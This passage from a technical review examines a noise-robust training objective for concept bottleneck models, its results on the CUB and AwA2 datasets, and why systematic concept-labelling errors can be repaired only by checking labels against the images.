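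If *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label, the standard objective pulls the prediction towards that label with strength 1 − *p*, while the new objective does so with an average strength of (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.5, the new objective reduces the pull of a wrong label from 0.5 to 0.25.

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort the updates less under the new objective, but correct labels also have less effect on the updates. If the model gives a correct label a probability of 0.9, that label's effect falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the effect of a wrong label with a probability of 0.1 falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. Halving the standard objective would also satisfy the inequality in the proof, so the proof doesn't explain why the new objective works better.

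It does work better in most of their tests. In one, they imitated a worker who confuses related concepts, such as brown and red wings, by changing labels within groups. These are the results for ordinary bottleneck models, with the standard objective first and the new one second:

| Chance of altering a group | CUB: species accuracy | CUB: concept AUC | AwA2: class accuracy | AwA2: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
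| 10% | 74.1% / 79.6% | 91.4% / 94.1% | 87.9% / 89.4% | 92.2% / 94.3% |
| 20% | 71.9% / 79.3% | 85.1% / 89.3% | 88.0% / 88.9% | 87.7% / 90.1% |
| 30% | 68.1% / 78.4% | 75.7% / 80.4% | 88.0% / 88.3% | 81.5% / 84.5% |
| 40% | 68.2% / 78.0% | 65.2% / 69.5% | 87.8% / 87.7% | 73.5% / 88.9% |

The last figure may be a misprint, since it is hard to see why the concept AUC would rise from 84.5% to 88.9% as the labels get worse.

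On CUB, the new objective preserved species accuracy far better than concept AUC. With no added errors, the model had a species accuracy of 80.0% and a concept AUC of 95.2%. At the highest error rate, species accuracy fell by only 2 points, but concept AUC fell by almost 26. The concept scores then described the birds poorly but could still be used to predict the species well.

In another test on CUB, Penaloza and colleagues added more label errors where the original worker had been less certain, from a 10% error rate for labels rated "definitely" to 40% for those with the lowest rating. The new objective raised species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3% and concept AUC from 87.6% to 91.3%. It adds about 5% to the training time.

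Some of the advantage may come from a difference in training. Penaloza and colleagues replaced a random quarter of the predicted concepts with the concepts' labels when training models with the new objective. They mention doing the same for concept embedding models, but not for ordinary bottleneck models with the standard objective. Their analysis also assumes that the class labels are always correct, although they cite a study that found wrong labels on 12% of the animal images in ImageNet's validation set.

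### Errors that only relabelling can repair

Both bottleneck studies add random errors to class-level labels, and such errors are unusually easy to remove. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, all with the same labels before any are flipped. A majority vote within each species would leave about one label in several thousand wrong if 20% were flipped, and about 14% wrong if 40% were. Majority voting, Koh and colleagues' original remedy, would therefore probably work better against these errors than either new training method.

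Real labelling errors often have a cause in the image. If workers tend to mark a hidden belly as yellow when the breast is yellow, the same mistake will recur in most photographs of some species. Taking a vote among the workers won't correct the mistake, and more photographs will add more examples of it. Robust training can't remove it either, because "yellow breast" fits the labels better than "yellow belly" does. On test images with the same mistake, a model that learned the intended concept would score worse than one that learned the mistake. The wrongly labelled concepts in the cropped Broden images went unnoticed for a similar reason.

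Someone therefore has to check the labels against the photographs, starting with the test set, because scores mean little if the test labels are unchecked. This is practical for probes. With 250 training and 100 test images per concept, checking all 112 CUB concepts would take about 39,000 judgements. When a concept is rare, most of the benefit comes from checking the "present" labels, about a third of which were wrong in the relabelled CUB sample.

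Relabelling CUB for a bottleneck model that needs every concept labelled on every image would take about 1.3 million judgements. One alternative is to keep only the checked labels and leave the rest blank. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests training with missing labels by deleting 30% to 70% of the concept labels at random, and the models can skip the blanks. But checking 350 images per concept would leave 97% of the labels blank. That is closer to the situation Debole and colleagues designed their method for, which spreads expert labels from 1% of the images to the rest.
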